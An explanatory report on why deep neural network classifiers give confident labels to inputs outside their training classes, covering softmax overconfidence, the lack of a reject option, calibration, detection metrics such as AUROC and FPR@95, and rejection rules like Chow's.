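# Why deep neural networks fail to detect unknown inputs

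## What is an unknown input, and how is the failure to detect one measured?

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Deep neural networks learn to do this from labelled examples, and they are often very accurate on photographs, speech and text. But some of the inputs they receive in use belong to no class on the list. If a network trained to tell cats from dogs is given a photograph of an aeroplane, it can only output "cat" or "dog", and it may well do so with more than 95% confidence.

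The aeroplane is an unknown input because it belongs to none of the classes in the training data. A dog is a known input for this network, even in a photograph that looks somewhat different from the training ones. Ideally, the system would flag the aeroplane instead of labelling it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives two examples. A food classifier should reject a selfie, and a self-driving car should warn the driver and hand over control when it detects an object it was not trained on.

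Most training methods rely on the closed-world assumption that inputs in use will come from the same distribution, and so the same classes, as the training examples. For example, the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) explain that training a model only on cats and dogs implicitly assumes that no other classes exist. Ordinary testing does not expose the problem because the test set also contains only cats and dogs, so a network can classify 99% of its test photographs correctly without ever being tested on an aeroplane.

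The confidence figure comes out of a short chain of computations. The network's layers first turn the picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer combines the features into one raw score for each class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. For the two-class network, with z standing for a logit, softmax gives

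p(dog) = exp(z_dog) / (exp(z_dog) + exp(z_cat)).

If the aeroplane picture produces a logit of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the output is 95% dog and 5% cat. The 95% is the dog class's share of a total that the network divides only between dogs and cats, though people tend to read it as the chance that the picture shows a dog.

High values like this occur even for inputs with no content. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They attribute such values partly to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between outputs.

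### Two kinds of shift

An input can differ from the training photographs in what it shows (semantic shift) or only in how it looks (covariate shift). An aeroplane is an example of the first, and a dog photographed at night, out of focus or drawn in pencil is an example of the second. In most applications, the system should reject the aeroplane but still label the blurred dog "dog". Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, that a person sorting dogs from cars would not mark an odd-looking dog as something new.

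The formal definitions are not fully settled. Write x for the input and y for its label. Researchers mostly agree that under covariate shift, the distribution of x changes while the probability of each label given x stays the same. For semantic shift, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, hold the distribution of x fixed and let only the labels change. Yang and colleagues note that new classes also change the inputs, which seems closer to the practical case, since photographs of aeroplanes do not look like photographs of cats. Zhang and colleagues found that even the founding papers never formally defined "out-of-distribution". They proposed a definition that requires, roughly, that nearly all of the new distribution's probability lie where the training distribution has almost none.

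Researchers also disagree about how to treat covariate shift. Valdenegro-Toro counts a dog of a breed missing from the training set as out-of-distribution. Yang and colleagues use the term mainly for new classes, but allow that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, a cautious system might reject anything that differs from its training data. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) take this cautious approach in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They want a detector to flag pen marks in photographs of skin lesions because the marks can make the network's answer less reliable, even though they don't change the diagnosis. Whether rejecting the unfamiliar dog is an error therefore depends on the application, and a detection rate means little unless the reader knows which inputs the detector was supposed to reject.

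Unknown inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training classes. For the cat-and-dog network, a fox is a near unknown, and an aeroplane or a handwritten digit is a far one. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. For a network trained on it, Zhang and colleagues take near unknowns from other collections of everyday objects, including bottles and apples, and use digits, textures and scenery as far unknowns.

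Near unknowns are usually harder to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 networks and reported the lowest performance on the unknowns closest in meaning to the training classes. Some of the evidence is circular, however. Zhang and colleagues could not draw a clear line by meaning around the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard large image collection, so they sorted their test sets into near and far by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near unknowns in those test sets are therefore harder by definition.

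The style of the pictures is a second complication. In the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near test sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far ones also differ obviously in appearance. A detector may therefore flag a far unknown because of its unfamiliar style rather than its new class. Visual similarity also doesn't always make detection harder. Anthony and colleagues found that one method detected red ink on skin photographs much better than black ink, though the red is closer to the colour of the lesions. Most of the 40 methods they tested did worse when a mark's colour differed from the colour of the region the network had learned to examine.

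Anomaly detection treats all normal inputs as one group and flags whatever deviates from it. Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection also require the system to sort known inputs into their classes. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class and keep some classes out of training, while OOD researchers train on one dataset and take their unknowns from others. Yang and colleagues conclude that open-set recognition and OOD detection address the same problem, semantic shift, and regret that the fields have developed in isolation. When Wang and colleagues ran methods from both fields on both sets of benchmarks, the methods that did well on one set tended to do well on the other.

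*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses "unknown" both for inputs from outside the training distribution and for known inputs that the network misclassifies, such as a cat that it labels "dog". This report uses the term more narrowly and counts the misclassified cat as a known input.

### Scores, thresholds and the two usual measures

To detect unknown inputs, a system computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more familiar input, so the system accepts inputs at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. Some authors use the opposite convention.

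The baseline score, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the network's largest softmax output, used without modification. It requires almost no extra computation because the network already produces the softmax outputs. The aeroplane above has an MSP of 0.95, so a system with a threshold of 0.90 accepts it as a dog. Raising the threshold to 0.97 makes the system reject the aeroplane, along with every real dog that scores below 0.97.

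One objection to MSP is that it measures how clearly one known class beats the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to all detectors that rely on an ordinary classifier's uncertainty or features. The scores can still be useful in practice if unknown inputs tend to get lower ones, which researchers can measure.

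The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose three known inputs score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two unknown ones score 0.90 and 0.60. Of the six pairs of one known and one unknown input, the known input scores higher in all but one (0.70 against 0.90), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

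AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can be badly overconfident about unknown inputs and still rank them fairly well against known ones. In the experiment with random noise, the digit network's average confidence on the noise was 91%, yet MSP reached an AUROC of 0.90 because real digits mostly scored even higher. It would be wrong to read the 91% as a probability, but a well-placed threshold would still catch much of the noise.

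AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of unknown inputs the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. For example, suppose a system is tested on 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown inputs, with the threshold set so that it accepts 950 of the known ones. If it also accepts 600 of the unknown ones, FPR@95 is 60%. The system has then correctly rejected 400 unknown inputs and wrongly rejected 50 known ones.

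Neither measure accounts for how rare unknown inputs are, although rarity affects what share of rejections are correct. Suppose the same system receives 10,000 inputs, of which only 100 are unknown. It detects 40 of them and misses 60, but it also rejects 495 known inputs, so only about one in thirteen rejected inputs is unknown.

Papers differ in which inputs they treat as the positive class when computing FPR@95, so published figures also need checking for this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the definition just given. Zhang and colleagues treat the unknown inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unknowns. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

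Zhang and colleagues found that MSP, applied to a standard network trained on ImageNet, reached an AUROC of 0.76 on near unknowns and 0.85 on far ones. They then added corrupted images, pictures in other styles and newly collected photographs to the known inputs, all from the same 1,000 classes. MSP's AUROC fell to 0.61 for near unknowns and 0.72 for far ones, and most of the other detectors also lost more than 0.10 on near unknowns. This is probably because detectors flag unusual-looking known inputs as if they belonged to new classes. The network's accuracy on the known inputs also fell, from 76% to 54%, so some of those rejections would have prevented a wrong label, a benefit that AUROC doesn't measure.

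*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a harder version of the test, in which every known input has undergone covariate shift and the unknowns differ only in class. The 14 existing detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.69, and the best version of the paper's own method scored 0.80.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make bad mistakes on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The score was the network's uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread its probability over the ten digits. The AUROC was 0.97, but some garments still got very low uncertainty and some malformed digits got high uncertainty, so no threshold separated the two groups completely.

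### Four failures behind missed unknowns

Four weaknesses help explain why networks fail to detect unknown inputs. Their softmax outputs are overconfident, often giving one class a high probability for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A standard classifier cannot reject an input, so it gives every input a known label. Networks also rely partly on features that have little to do with what the object is, such as background, texture and colour, and an unknown input can share these with a known class. Finally, small changes to an input, some too slight for a person to see, can alter its label and detection score.

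Researchers have studied these failures mostly in separate bodies of work. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error, and Hendrycks and Gimpel left their detection to a different paper. The option to reject an input has a longer history, which Yang and colleagues trace to early work on abstention in models simpler than deep networks.

The four causes are grouped here for convenience and are not an established list. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to one. It mentions overconfidence, classifiers that leave little room for the unknown, misleading correlations learned in training, and covariate shift, but as parts of a wider review rather than as one set. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) instead classifies errors by the source of the input, separating errors on data like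 the training data, errors that appear when the distribution changes, and errors that an adversary provokes. In that scheme, the aeroplane labelled "dog" falls under a change of distribution, whether the cause was an overconfident softmax, a missing option to reject or a patch of blue background.

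## Why does a network give confident answers to inputs unlike its training data?

Softmax uses only the differences between a network's logits to turn them into percentages. Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 10, 2 and 1 for one picture and 2, −6 and −7 for another. The second set is the first with 8 subtracted from each number, so softmax gives the first class 99.95% both times, even though its logit is much lower for the second picture.

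The reason is easier to see after dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z₁), where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three logits:

p(class 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(z₂ − z₁) + exp(z₃ − z₁)).

For both pictures the differences are −8 and −9, so softmax gives identical answers. Low logits for every class could mean that a picture shows none of them, but softmax discards that information. Some other detection scores, such as the energy score, keep it. But the overall level of the logits is not a reliable measure of evidence. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the training error unchanged, so ordinary training does not constrain that level.

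A network gives a confident answer whenever one logit is well above the others. Training makes this gap large on the training examples, and it often stays large on inputs that look nothing like them.

### How training widens the gaps

Most classifiers learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. In a two-class network where the correct logit exceeds the other by m, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). A gap of 3 gives 95% confidence and a loss of 0.049, a gap of 6 gives 99.75% and 0.0025, and a gap of 12 gives 99.9994% and 0.000006. The prediction is correct in all three cases, but training keeps widening the gap because doing so always lowers the loss, which never reaches zero.

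*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) treats the logits as a vector with a direction and a length. The direction alone determines the predicted label, but once that label is correct, training can still reduce the loss by making the vector longer.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) notes that, with unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest when a network's outputs are perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match the true frequencies. But training sets are finite, and a large network can often classify every training example correctly. The loss on those examples is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of 100%.

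This result has a precise version for linear classifiers, which compute their scores as weighted sums of the inputs. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when such a classifier can separate the training data without error, no finite set of weights minimises the loss, and the weights grow without limit under gradient descent, the standard training procedure. The weights grow slowly, roughly in proportion to log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million would roughly double the weights and cut the loss a thousandfold.

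The proof assumes a fixed step size and no weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. It extends to several classes, but it covers deep networks only in a restricted setting where a single layer is trained. Real training also stops after a limited number of steps. The theorem explains why confidence tends to rise, but it doesn't determine how high confidence will be in a particular network.

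Measurements on deep networks show the same tendency. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) tracked the length of the logit vector during training and found that it grew for both known and unknown inputs, as expected, since the same weights process both. Suppose an unknown input produces logits of 2 and 1, which softmax turns into 73% confidence. If training makes all the logits four times larger, they become 8 and 4, and the confidence rises to 98%, even though the network has learned nothing new about the input. The loss doesn't correct this increase because it is computed only on known inputs.

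The effect is strongest on examples that the network learned early. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* cites Geifman and colleagues (2019), who found that networks become overconfident on these easy examples as training continues. They improved the ranking of confidence scores by using copies of the network saved earlier in training.

### Confidence far from the training data

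Training fixes the network's behaviour on and near the training examples, but its output for other inputs depends largely on its architecture. Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes such a network almost completely confident in its answer.

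The theorem applies to networks that are piecewise linear. This means that the space of possible inputs divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers all give this result when combined with ReLUs and the usual kinds of pooling. In region r, the logits are

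f(x) = V_r x + a_r,

where V_r is a matrix with one row of weights for each class and a_r is a list of constants. The theorem assumes that no V_r has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and any small ε > 0, there is a scale α > 0 and a class k such that the network gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε on the input αx. As α grows, the probability tends to 1.

The proof follows the input outwards from the origin as α increases. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

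α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j),

where v_k and v_j are the two classes' rows of weights. Let k be the class for which v_k·x is largest. The first term then grows in proportion to α while the second stays fixed, so every gap between class k and another class grows without limit. Softmax turns gaps of that size into a probability close to 1. Ties between classes could break the argument, but because no two rows are identical, they occur only for a vanishingly small set of inputs.

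A simple example is a network with one input, x, and two logits, x and −x. It gives the first class a probability of 88% at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 5. If all the training examples lay between −1 and 1, the network would be most confident where it had no data. Dividing the logits by a constant, as the calibration method called temperature scaling does, only moves the high confidence to larger inputs. With a constant of 10, the confidence at x = 5 falls to 73%, but it reaches 99.995% again at x = 50.

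This confidence comes partly from how the network computes its logits, not from softmax alone. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, an older design whose logits are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. These functions fade to zero far from all the examples, so the logits become equal and softmax divides the probability evenly among the classes. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, the design behind most current language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

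### What happens with real pixel values

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so can't be scaled up indefinitely. They tested how much this limit matters by taking 10,000 pictures of random noise and multiplying the pixel values until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Training the digit network to be unsure about noise raised its factor to 3 × 10¹⁵ but did not remove the effect.

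Even after the scaled values were cut back to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the pictures got more than 95% confidence from the ordinarily trained networks. The pixel limit therefore doesn't prevent high confidence, but the pictures are peculiar. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and cutting off the excess leaves almost nine in ten values at the maximum, so the result is closer to a blank white image than to noise.

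In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already used a different method, an evolutionary algorithm, to find meaningless pictures that a network labels with high confidence. The algorithm changes pictures at random and keeps a new version whenever the network gives it higher confidence for some class than it gave any earlier picture. The procedure does not require the pictures to look like the class.

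In fewer than 50 generations, every run on the digit network produced unrecognisable images for all ten digits, which the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, a well-known network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels one by one, the median confidence over all the classes was 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. When the algorithm used a generator that draws regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, which is similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs.

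Many of the fooling pictures worked on more than one network. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a second copy of AlexNet from a different random start, it gave about 64% of them the same label as the first copy did. When they averaged the outputs of three different networks, their search still found pictures that received at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Retraining with the fooling pictures as an extra class did not help the digit network, even after 15 rounds of new pictures and retraining. The ImageNet network's median confidence on newly evolved pictures fell from 88% to 12% after retraining. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator into the fooling class, so it had probably learned to detect the generator's style.

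Nguyen and colleagues suggest that networks do this because a classifier learns boundaries between classes, and these divide up the whole space of possible pictures, including the enormous part that contains no training examples. A picture can be far from every real picture of a starfish and still lie deep inside the region that the network assigns to "starfish". Confidence was lowest for breeds of cats and dogs, of which ImageNet has many. One explanation they offer is that it is difficult to find a picture that scores high for one breed without also scoring high for similar breeds, and softmax divides the probability among them.

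The experiment shows that a search can find pictures for which a network gives answers with unjustified high confidence. It doesn't show how often a network will receive such a picture by accident, because the algorithm selected the pictures for high confidence. Measuring that frequency requires tests on unknown inputs that nobody has optimised.

### How confident are networks about ordinary unknown inputs?

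Hein and colleagues ran such tests on real images with ordinarily trained networks. The table gives some of the results and, for comparison, the networks' confidence on test images like those they were trained on. The networks were trained with weight decay, which reduces overconfidence, so these figures probably understate the problem for networks trained without it.

| Training data | Test images | Mean confidence | AUROC | FPR@95 |
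|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Digits (known) | 99% | – | – |
| | Handwritten letters | 82% | 0.88 | 37% |
| | Clothing | 65% | 0.97 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (known) | 95% | – | – |
| | House numbers | 80% | 0.85 | 78% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 76% | 0.86 | 72% |
| | Classrooms | 74% | 0.87 | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 (known) | 75% | – | – |
| | House numbers | 57% | 0.71 | 87% |
| | Classrooms | 59% | 0.69 | 89% |

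CIFAR-100 is an image dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 different classes. A ten-class network that spread its confidence evenly would give each class 10%, so 80% confidence about a house number is very high. But it is lower than the 95% the same network gives known images, which is why the AUROC is well above 0.5.

The network trained on CIFAR-100 was less confident about unknown images, yet it was worse at detecting them. Its confidence on known images was also low, at 75%, so the scores for known and unknown images overlapped more. Detection therefore depends on the difference in confidence between known and unknown inputs, and a low average confidence on unknown inputs is not enough.

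These results broadly match the earlier tests that established MSP as the baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit network pictures of printed letters as well as random noise. Its confidence on the letters averaged 92%, with an AUROC of 0.85. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenery, with an AUROC of 0.95. It was more confident on the known images it misclassified, averaging 80%.

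They also tested text classifiers. One network learned to sort messages from 15 internet discussion groups by topic. On messages from five other groups, its average confidence was 65% and the AUROC was 0.75. In a similar test on news stories, with 40 topics in training and 12 new ones, the AUROC was 0.95. Some of their other tests did not involve unknown inputs as defined here. For example, a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles was 93% confident on average about words from blogs, and the AUROC was only 0.61. The AUROC was low partly because blogs contain the same parts of speech as newspapers, so there was little to detect.

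Five years after MSP was introduced, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

### Why good calibration is not enough

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the inputs it labels with 80% confidence. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group a network's answers by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

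*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that networks of the time were much worse calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small network of an older design, had a calibration error of 4.9%, while a network with 110 layers had a calibration error of 16.5%. The larger network was more accurate, but its confidence had risen more than its accuracy. Two networks trained on ImageNet had calibration errors of 5.5% and 6.3%.

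Guo and colleagues' explanation is that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on them rose, because its probabilities were becoming less accurate. Calibration errors were larger in wider and deeper networks and in those trained with less weight decay, though Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that these factors were the cause.

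Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out data, reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that some of the most accurate, including newer designs such as vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. These newer models stayed better calibrated than older designs when the test images were blurred, replaced with drawings or otherwise changed.

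None of this shows that a network's confidence is reliable on unknown inputs. Guo and colleagues assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The changed images that Minderer and colleagues used still show ImageNet classes, so each has a correct label that the network could give. Results under this kind of change, called covariate shift, may not carry over to new classes.

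A network can't be calibrated in the usual sense on unknown inputs alone. Every label it can give is wrong, so its confidence would have to be 0% to match its accuracy. But its softmax outputs sum to one, so with K classes the largest is at least 1/K. For example, a network that classifies images as cats or dogs is at least 50% confident even when the image shows an aeroplane.

A small share of unknown inputs can also make a well-calibrated network overconfident. Suppose a network is 90% confident about 900 known inputs and labels 90% of them correctly. If it then labels 100 unknown inputs with 80% confidence and gets them all wrong, its average confidence over all 1,000 inputs is 89%, but its accuracy is only 81%. No test on the known inputs would have revealed this gap.

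Correcting the calibration does not necessarily improve detection either. Suppose the cat-and-dog network produces a gap of 3 between its logits for an aeroplane and a gap of 2 for a real dog. It is then 95% confident about the aeroplane and 88% about the dog. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves the logits and lowers these figures to 82% and 73%, but the aeroplane still ranks above the dog. In a two-class network, temperature scaling preserves the ranking of every pair of inputs, so it leaves the AUROC of MSP unchanged. With more classes, the ranking can change, but the method is not designed to separate known inputs from unknown ones.

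### Why softmax confidence still separates many unknown inputs

MSP can still detect unknown inputs, even though softmax ignores the level of the logits and ReLU networks grow more confident far from their data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) try to explain why in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They note that softmax confidence reaches AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 in common image tests, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

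Part of their explanation concerns how the last layer combines features into logits. Write h for the list of features that an input produces and w_k for the weights that the last layer uses for class k. Both can be seen as arrows, and apart from a small constant, the logit for class k is

z_k = |w_k| · |h| · cos θ_k,

where |w_k| and |h| are the lengths of the arrows and θ_k is the angle between them. The logit is large if the features are strong and point in the direction of that class.

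In trained networks, the class arrows tend to have similar lengths and spread out evenly. With three classes, for example, the arrows might each have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. A known input whose feature arrow has length 8 and points towards class 1 then gets logits of 8, −4 and −4, and a confidence of 99.999%. If an unknown input produces an arrow of length 1 in the same direction, its logits are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the confidence is only 69%. An arrow of length 8 halfway between two classes gets logits of 4, 4 and −8, and a confidence of 50%. Weak features and unfamiliar combinations of features can both reduce confidence.

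Pearce and colleagues argue that unknown inputs often produce such features because deep networks act as filters. Training makes the later layers respond to patterns that distinguish the known classes, and most unrelated pictures contain few of these patterns. In one example, they trained a network on three of the ten digits. The feature arrows of six real digits were between 8 and 10 long, while those of four pictures of clothing were between 1.3 and 3.9 long. The network was between 56% and 68% confident about three of the garments, but 99% confident about the fourth.

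The filter worked less well when the network was trained on three kinds of clothing and tested on digits. The network assigned confidences of 60%, 88%, 99.8% and 100% to four images of digits. The digit with 100% confidence produced a feature vector whose length and direction were within the range of real clothing, so the last layer could not distinguish it from a garment.

To test whether the even spread of the class arrows matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed the arrows in various arrangements before training the rest of a network to distinguish three digits. Every version classified at least 99% of the digits correctly. With clothing as the unknown inputs, the AUROC was 0.99 for evenly spread arrows but only 0.70 to 0.74 for three less regular arrangements. Networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well their confidence separates unknown inputs from known ones.

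They also sampled more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. The ones that a digit network was most confident about had recognisable traces of digits. A random sample like this shows what kinds of patterns tend to get high confidence. The result is compatible with the fooling pictures because those came from an evolutionary search, which can find rare exceptions.

Pearce and colleagues also dispute the relevance of the ReLU theorem. The theorem concerns inputs made stranger by scaling up all their values, but a digit with brighter pixels is arguably still the same digit. A photograph of a new class isn't a training photograph with its values scaled up, and it usually produces weaker features. This is a good reason not to use the theorem to predict how often ordinary unknown images will get high confidence. The objection doesn't make the theorem false, and it is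 less reassuring for data without natural limits, such as sensor readings or financial figures.

The growth of logits during training is also compatible with this account. If training makes all the logits larger, confidence rises on both known and unknown inputs, and the ranking of those inputs by confidence can stay largely the same.

### When softmax confidence fails to separate them

Pearce and colleagues list several conditions under which the separation breaks down. If the logits become very large, the computer rounds the highest softmax probability to exactly 1 for many inputs, so it can no longer rank them. If the known classes resemble each other, the network is rightly unsure about some known inputs, and these become hard to distinguish from unknown ones. Shallow networks with only a few input numbers can filter out very little, and their confidence does grow with distance from the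 training data.

The remaining causes concern the features. Some unknown inputs produce features that lie beyond those of the known inputs, in a part of the feature space where softmax is even more confident. Others produce nearly the same features as known inputs, so no score computed from those features can separate the two, whether or not it uses softmax.

To estimate how much softmax and overlapping features each contribute, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on five image collections and tested each network on the other four. They compared softmax with a density score, which measures how common an input's features are among the training examples. This score can detect features outside the usual range even where softmax is confident. The average AUROC was 0.884 for softmax and 0.926 for the density score. They attribute the 0.042 difference mainly to softmax. The density score still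 falls 0.074 short of a perfect 1, which they attribute to overlapping features.

Whether softmax or overlap accounted for more of the loss depended on the training data. For the clothing network, softmax accounted for a loss of 0.097 and overlap for 0.015. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, softmax accounted for 0.020 and overlap for 0.175. The method counts every error of the density score as overlap. Pearce and colleagues tuned that score carefully, but if a better one exists, their figures overstate the effect of overlap and understate that of softmax. The unknown inputs came from unrelated image collections, so the results may not hold for near unknowns.

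More recently, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) also focused on features. In *Known Meets Unknown*, they attribute overconfidence to unknown inputs whose features overlap with those of known classes. They tested detection on three datasets from industrial control systems, each time withholding half the classes from training. On one dataset, GAS, six existing methods or variants detected between 16% and 82% of the unknown inputs, and their own method detected 89%. The method that detected 16% on GAS detected 99.9% on another of the three datasets, so good results on one kind of data are a poor guide to results on another.

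These detection rates don't measure softmax confidence, so they support the explanation only indirectly. The 89% is also probably optimistic, because Zhao and colleagues chose their method's settings using some examples from the same unknown classes that appeared in the test. A deployed system would not have such examples in advance.

The benchmark results in the previous section showed that covariate shift in the known inputs also weakens the separation. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) still describes overconfidence on unfamiliar data as an obstacle to using deep networks where safety matters. He proposes networks that can assign belief to a set of classes when the evidence doesn't favour a single one.

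## Why can a standard classifier not answer "none of these"?

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) points out that softmax cannot return "none of the known classes", because the probabilities it assigns to those classes must add up to 1. If the cat-and-dog network gave the aeroplane a lower probability of being a dog, it would have to give it a higher probability of being a cat. A standard classifier has to choose from its list, whereas a language model can write that it doesn't know.

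Every training example belongs to a known class. The most that the network can learn from them is how probable each class is if the input belongs to one of the known classes. The chance that a picture x shows a dog is the product of two probabilities:

P(dog | x) = P(known | x) × P(dog | x, known).

The softmax output estimates only the second factor. If every input belongs to a known class, the first factor is 1 and omitting it changes nothing. For an aeroplane, the first factor is 0, and the second has no correct value for the network to learn.

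### Chow's rule and the probability it leaves out

The simplest reject option is a threshold on MSP, and Chow's rule, published in 1970, gives the best threshold when all inputs are known. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct label costs nothing. If the most likely class has probability p, labelling the input costs 1 − p on average, while rejecting it costs c. Rejection is cheaper when 1 − p > c, so the system should reject whenever

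p < 1 − c.

If rejecting an input is a fifth as bad as misclassifying it, the system should accept an input only when the predicted class has a probability above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the exact probability doesn't matter above that threshold, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The rule works well for ambiguous inputs from known classes, such as a blurred photo of an animal that could be a cat or a dog.

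Now suppose that the network gives "dog" 99%, but there is a 50% chance that the input is unknown. The chance that the picture shows a dog is then 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5%. Labelling it "dog" has an expected loss of 0.505, compared with 0.2 for rejecting it. Chow's rule, applied to the softmax output, still accepts the picture because 99% is above the 80% threshold.

To correct the rule, the system would have to estimate the chance that each input is unknown. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) extends Chow's setting by assuming that a share π of inputs comes from a separate distribution of unknown inputs. Write q(x) for how probable the picture is among unknown inputs and r(x) for how probable it is among known ones. By Bayes' rule,

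P(unknown | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) r(x)).

If 1% of inputs are unknown, this chance reaches one half for a picture that is 99 times as probable among unknown inputs as among known ones. If π = 0, the chance is always zero, which is Chow's original setting. A standard classifier does not estimate π, q or r. Its training data contain no information about π or q. They do contain information about r, but the network learns only which class a picture belongs to, not how common such pictures are.

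*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule that uses both kinds of information. It charges c_in for rejecting a known input, c_out for accepting an unknown one and 1 − c_in − c_out for mislabelling a known one. If known and unknown inputs are equally common, the system should reject when

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p) + c_out · q(x)/r(x) > c_in.

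With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, the best rule still rejects an input with 99% confidence if q(x)/r(x) is above 0.65. The paper also constructs cases in which Chow's rule accepts every input that the best rule rejects, and others in which it makes the opposite mistake. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, distinguishes uncertain inputs from unknown ones.

### How well do thresholds work in practice?

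*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) reports a test in which a threshold failed badly. The test used a form of radio fingerprinting, which identifies a source from patterns in its radio traffic. The system observes when a 5G base station schedules a device to send or receive data, and how much. From five minutes of these records, it infers which of three families of neural network the device is training.

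The system was good at its ordinary task, with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false identifications) of 0.93 out of 1. To test rejection, Shuvo and colleagues set a confidence threshold that kept about 90% of known recordings. The threshold rejected only 11.1% of unknown recordings, and rejecting a tenth of all recordings at random would have caught almost as many.

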